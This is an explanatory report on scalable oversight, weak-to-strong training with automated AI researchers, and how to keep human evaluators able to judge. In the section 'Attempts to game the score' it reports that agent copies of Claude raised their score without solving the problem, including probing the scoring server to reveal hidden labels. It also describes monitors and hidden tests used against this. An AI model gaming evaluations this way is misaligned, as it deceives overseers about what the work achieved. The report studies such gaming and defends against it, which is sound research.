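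In 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to try to improve the method. In the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion in predicting which of two chat answers people preferred. Two human researchers had reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had five days to improve on that. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum, while a separate server scored their attempts. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

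Giving each agent a different vague starting point, such as changing how much each training example counts, helped considerably. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates which of the weak model's labels are wrong:

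1. Before any training, the strong model compares each pair of answers in several wordings and in both orders, which shows how firmly it leans towards one.
2. The method estimates how often the weak model errs in different circumstances, such as when it is unsure or the strong model disagrees.
3. It combines the weak label and the strong model's leaning into a probability that each answer is the better one.
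4. The strong model trains on these probabilities. Its new judgments help to correct the estimates, and the process repeats.

Another method, which scored 0.75, keeps only the half of the examples whose labels best match patterns inside the strong model. Both methods favor the strong model over the supervisor when the two conflict. This works well when the strong model is right, but it could discard a human expert's correction when the model is wrong.

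### Attempts to game the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They picked the most common answer to maths problems, ran tests to find which programs in the coding task worked, and sorted programs by which model seemed to have written them, since some models were right more often. They trained from many random starting points and kept the run that scored highest by chance. For the examples they were least sure of, they changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

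None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, although they had tried to remove exploitable patterns from the data. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. The team detected and disqualified the entries that used the tricks, so the 0.97 doesn't come from them.

But the search that produced the 0.97 relied on correct labels. The agents couldn't see the labels, but they could submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that used them to score each one. A developer whose experts can't judge the task would have no such server. The more relevant test is whether a method found using known answers also works in settings where the agents had no chance to tune it.

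### New data and larger models

The best method did fairly well on new kinds of data, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the result of the best human-tuned method. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on coding worse. This method relied on the strong model's untrained judgment, which was much weaker on code. The researchers adjusted the methods' settings for the new data but left the methods themselves unchanged.

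The method that estimates wrong labels worked less well at larger scale. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training, it made no clear difference, because the model's initial leanings about which answers people found helpful were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they asked for those leanings too crudely, by having the model answer with a single letter before any reasoning, and they tried only this one idea.

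In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner made gaming harder. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would remove ten faults, such as flattery and deception, from small models. The agents never saw the test examples, a monitor read their code before each run, and a hidden test checked the results. The best methods passed the hidden test for all ten faults and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The variety of tests mattered, because methods tuned on a single test did not generalise.

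These agents, however, worked on a different kind of problem, in which every fault had public tests that could replace a judge. Chen and colleagues contrast this with scalable oversight, which they class as hard to supervise. Their safeguards would be useful in weak-to-strong research, but they don't supply the missing answers.

Experts would therefore still have to answer some questions themselves. About 240 randomly chosen questions would usually be enough to distinguish a model that is right 72% of the time from a supervisor who is right 60% of the time. A developer who tried hundreds of methods on the same 240 questions would tend to pick one whose score was inflated by luck, so the chosen method would need to be tested on a fresh set.

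### Are a weak model's mistakes like a person's?

Neither Anthropic's summary of its study nor the full account reports a test of whether a weak model makes the same kinds of mistakes as the people it stands in for, and there are reasons to expect that it makes different ones.

A very small model makes mistakes mostly because it has learned little. These mistakes may be scattered, and so fairly easy for a stronger model to ignore. People's mistakes often follow from shared beliefs. In Carro and colleagues' debate study, the judges who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed would have mislabelled every question that depended on whether they had.

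Strong models also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which contains misconceptions and arguments for them. They may therefore predict what a person would say more easily than what a weak model would say. Training on human labels could then teach them to reproduce the evaluators' mistakes.

People's mistakes can also change in response to the model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF had made those answers more convincing. Weak-to-strong experiments that begin with finished labels don't capture this effect, because the weak model's errors stay the same throughout training.

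On the other hand, a qualified expert makes far fewer mistakes than a half-billion-parameter model, and some of the expert's mistakes, such as slips from tiredness, are close to random. Experts can also say when they are unsure, which would help in deciding which labels to trust. So human supervision could be better or worse than the weak-model results suggest.

Researchers could use a version of sandwiching to test whether the high PGR figures from weak models predict what human supervisors can achieve. Non-specialists would label medical questions that specialists have already answered, and a strong model would train on those labels. A second copy of the strong model would train on labels from a weak model that is as accurate as the non-specialists. If the copy trained on human labels recovered much less of the gap, or repeated the non-specialists' mistakes on new questions, the figures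 from weak models would be a poor guide.

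## Keeping human evaluators able to judge

No matter how much of the judging a developer automates, people still have to decide what a good answer is, check model judges against their own verdicts, and take over when an automatic check fails. For example, physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, specialists vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and an audit found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. This work takes more skill than routine rating, but automation takes away the routine rating that helps keep people in practice.

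Researchers still dispute how much skill trained experts lose this way, as the argument over the colonoscopy study shows. If the loss is real, a developer has to know how much skill its evaluators need to keep and how to tell whether they still have it.

### Why a better checker can weaken its human backup

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff and automated checker look for errors together. They define verification capacity as people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual checker. It fades over time, and practice and training renew it:

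$$K_{\text{next}} = qK + u$$

Here K is people's current capacity, q is the share that survives to the next period, and u is what new practice and training add. Practice slows the work down because people do tasks that the AI would do faster.

Skill and the checker both supply evidence about whether an error is present, and the model adds the two together. If people wrongly flag 5% of sound work, the chance of detecting an error is

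$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{0.25 + K + G} - 1.645\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, G is the checker's evidence, and 0.25 is what people without special training can see for themselves. Suppose training raises K from 2 to 3. With a weak checker (G = 2.25), detection rises from 68% to 76%. With a strong one (G = 16), it rises from 99.6% to 99.7%, which is hardly worth paying for. With no checker at all, the same training would raise detection from 44% to 56%.

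Gan and Gan then calculate how much skill an organisation would maintain if it wanted to minimise the combined cost of errors, practice and training. The table shows the result after the checker has worked without a break for a long time:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while the checker works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
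| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation in this example foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors, so carelessness and greed don't explain its low reserve. An organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps an even smaller reserve. With the intermediate checker, its staff detect 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. A developer may be in that position if other people suffer most of the harm from a badly trained model.

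Over a long period, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest (8.8% against 15.0%). But these averages assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. Reinforcement learning can violate that assumption, because a model learns to make whatever errors its judge accepts. Staff also can't start rebuilding their skills until someone notices that the checker has failed, which may take a while.

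### How large the reserve has to be

An organisation could promise to retrain people once the checker fails, but skill keeps fading while they train. Suppose it needs a capacity of 1, loses 10% each period, and has to wait four periods before new training counts. Its existing capacity must then cover the moment of failure and the next three periods. A starting stock of K shrinks to 0.9K, 0.81K and finally 0.729K, so the requirement is

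$$0.9^3 K \geq 1 \qquad \text{and so} \qquad K \geq \frac{1}{0.729} \approx 1.372$$

In general, the organisation must start with the required capacity divided by q^(L − 1), where L is the number of periods before training counts. If a speciality took ten years to learn and the organisation lost 10% of its capacity each year, it would have to start with about 2.6 times the required capacity.

Trainees already in training reduce the starting stock needed. If they add 0.1 each period in the first example, they exactly replace what fades, and a starting stock of 1 is enough. A steady intake of beginners can therefore replace a large reserve.

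### What the model proves and what it assumes

Gan and Gan prove that, for an organisation that looks one period ahead, a better checker never raises investment in skill and usually lowers it. The proof assumes that human skill and the checker supply independent evidence. It also assumes that either the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3% or the checker can detect at least half of the errors without specialist help. The result may not hold for tools that make expertise more valuable. The reserve formula is arithmetic and does not depend on these assumptions. It holds for any loss rate and delay as long as no new skill arrives in the meantime.

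The detection figures in the table come from a simulation with made-up parameters, including a 15% loss of skill per period and a checker that is unavailable a fifth of the time. They illustrate how the mechanism could work and are not predictions about real evaluators. Researchers have not yet measured how quickly the ability to spot a particular error fades, how much practice preserves it, or how long it takes to rebuild.

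Gan and Gan propose a trial that could supply some of these numbers. Teams would receive a checking tool in random order and take regular tests without it. Randomly assigning extra training as well would show whether training can replace the lost practice.

### Rules that require recent practice

Aviation and nuclear power already have such requirements. Under the American rules that Gan and Gan describe, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an annual test and rehearse specified emergencies.

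Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. Among 126 airline pilots, it predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did, although better pilots may also choose to practise more. Encouraging practice without measuring it is harder to defend. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, and three years later government auditors found that the regulator lacked a good way to tell how often they did.

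### What a rule for evaluators could contain

An equivalent for evaluators could start with an unaided test. Specialists would plant known errors in answers they had verified, and mix these with sound answers. The sound answers are needed because an evaluator could catch every error by rejecting everything. Suppose a physician catches 50 of 100 planted errors and wrongly flags 5 of 100 sound answers. In the model's units, the physician's total evidence is 2.71. Catching 90% of the errors without raising more false alarms would take 8.56, more than three times as much.

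At five minutes per answer, this test takes about 17 hours. It can show that the physician is far below the 90% standard, but its standard error is about 0.8, too large for the test to detect a slight decline between tests. If each judgment takes a day, a developer would have to combine results from many people. The test also measures only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

The same cases can test the model judge. If experts have independently established the right verdicts, a drop in the judge's score on fresh answers from the current model would reveal a previously unnoticed failure.

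Evaluators also need real cases to practise on. A developer who audits a model judge already needs expert grades on a random sample of answers. If the experts grade these before seeing any AI verdict, and later learn which ones they got wrong, the audit doubles as practice. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, and giving them a break or retraining when they miss planted errors. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for performance reviews.

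Beginners need more than a refresher, and paid junior evaluation posts could replace some of the entry-level work that AI takes over. A junior lawyer, for instance, would judge memos independently and give reasons before discussing them with a senior colleague. According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), some institutions already require trainees to handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI. In science, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that students run experiments and reproduce known results even when a model has already predicted the outcome. These proposals are sensible, but they leave open whether someone can learn to judge legal strategy by grading memos without ever practising law.

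Recruiting more raters also wouldn't immediately provide more people able to write criteria or settle disagreements. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose by 60% and its list of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach a decision, grew by only 32%.

### Auditing what people understand

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which test whether people understand work they are already responsible for, whereas planted errors test whether someone can find a fault in unfamiliar work. The audits are meant for AI research inside the leading laboratories, where models now write most of the code.

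An independent auditor chooses an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, studies it, and then questions the team at short notice. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer for them. Every important aspect of the design, code and process needs at least one team member who can explain it adequately. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field understands.

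If the team fails, the laboratory pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has corrected the shortfall. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything.

Auditors would need to check only a random sample of the work. If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because 1 − 0.75¹⁷ is about 0.99. At a failure rate of 5%, a 99% chance requires 90 audits. A single failure is weak evidence of a widespread problem, though, because even at a 5% failure rate, 17 audits would find at least one failure 58% of the time.

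Bodkin and colleagues offer code reviews in open-source AI projects as evidence that people are paying less attention. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per line of code fell by more than half, whether or not the code showed signs of AI use. Reviewers may have had less to object to, and the researchers treat the figure only as a warning sign. The audits have not yet been tried, and a team could still prepare for one at the last minute.

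The format would also suit people who write rubrics or approve model judges. An auditor could ask them why a criterion carries its weight, or which errors the judge tends to miss. A good answer would show that the person understands the grading system, but not that they could grade the work themselves, so a developer would still need the planted errors.

### Frameworks and legal duties

Practice can't fix every failure of oversight. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), overseers must have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to act, and a useful action must be available. More practice helps a physician who misjudges a drug interaction, but it doesn't help if the screen leaves out the patient's other medicines.

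Gaube and colleagues turn this into a template for recording who oversees what, with which skills and powers. When they applied it to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. They recognise that using AI may erode the expertise needed to oversee it and call for long-term investment in training, but do not settle which skills to fund.

The European Union's AI Act sets similarly general requirements for competence. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

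According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments of July 2026, these high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments also weakened Article 4, which already applies. Providers and users of AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they need not guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. None of these three articles sets a standard of skill for the people whose ratings train a model.

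### Who would pay

Junior posts would cost little for a large developer. A hundred full-time posts at $50 an hour, the median advertised rate for AI training work, would cost about $10 million a year, or 2% of OpenAI's forecast spending on training data for 2026. Senior staff would also have to give their time. The harder problem is that a rival can hire the juniors once they are good, as one law firm can hire another's trainees.

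Singh and colleagues model firms that can keep people involved in work that AI does better. This lowers output today but gives the firms skilled staff for when the AI fails. If workers can't leave, a firm invests most in the least skilled, who have the most to learn. If workers can leave and care a lot about learning, firms use training to attract them. Investment may then shift towards people who are already nearly as good as the AI, because extra skill is worth most to them. If workers can leave but care little about learning, firms invest less because they risk losing the people they train. One firm may also train workers while another hires from the shared pool.

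The theory predicts that competition for talent would favour people who need the least training, which is discouraging for beginners. But it assumes that firms can't compete on pay, and that doesn't describe expert rating well, because advertised rates in the same field vary several-fold. Many raters are also contractors who can work for several developers, so each developer has even less reason to train them.

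Developers who draw on the same experts could share the cost, for example through a levy that pays for junior posts in each profession. Insurers might also reward firms that keep their people skilled, but *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) concludes that expanding AI liability insurance does not help buyers recognise when people have kept their skills unless insurers inspect how those people work with the AI. As part of that inspection, insurers could review results from unaided tests.

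### Should developers make human judgment unnecessary instead?

The same money could go into better automatic checks and model judges. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note that automation could improve oversight by giving researchers more time for it and better tools. But it could also leave them without the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. Mitchell and colleagues object to the stronger view that well-aligned AI will make oversight obsolete, because it relies on advances nobody has demonstrated and because weakened human judgment would also spoil the training meant to align the AI.

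In Gan and Gan's illustration, a developer can use the best checker and still keep people able to judge. The combined cost of errors, practice and training is 1.20 per period with the intermediate checker and 0.70 with the best one. Requiring people to detect at least half of the errors whenever the checker fails raises the second figure by about 15%, to 0.81, which is still about a third below the figure for the intermediate checker. But to detect 99% of errors without a checker, people would need more than six times the capacity that the organisation with the intermediate checker maintains.

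At that level, a second independent checker or a pause may be the better protection. A developer can usually halt a training run while it looks for help, unlike a pilot in mid-air, so it may need a smaller reserve than an airline. Pausing helps only if qualified people already exist somewhere, because a pause of a few weeks won't produce a specialist who takes ten years to train.

The case for doing without human skill is strongest for formal proofs of well-established statements. For treatment plans or legal strategy, a developer would still need experts in order to show that a model judge can replace them.
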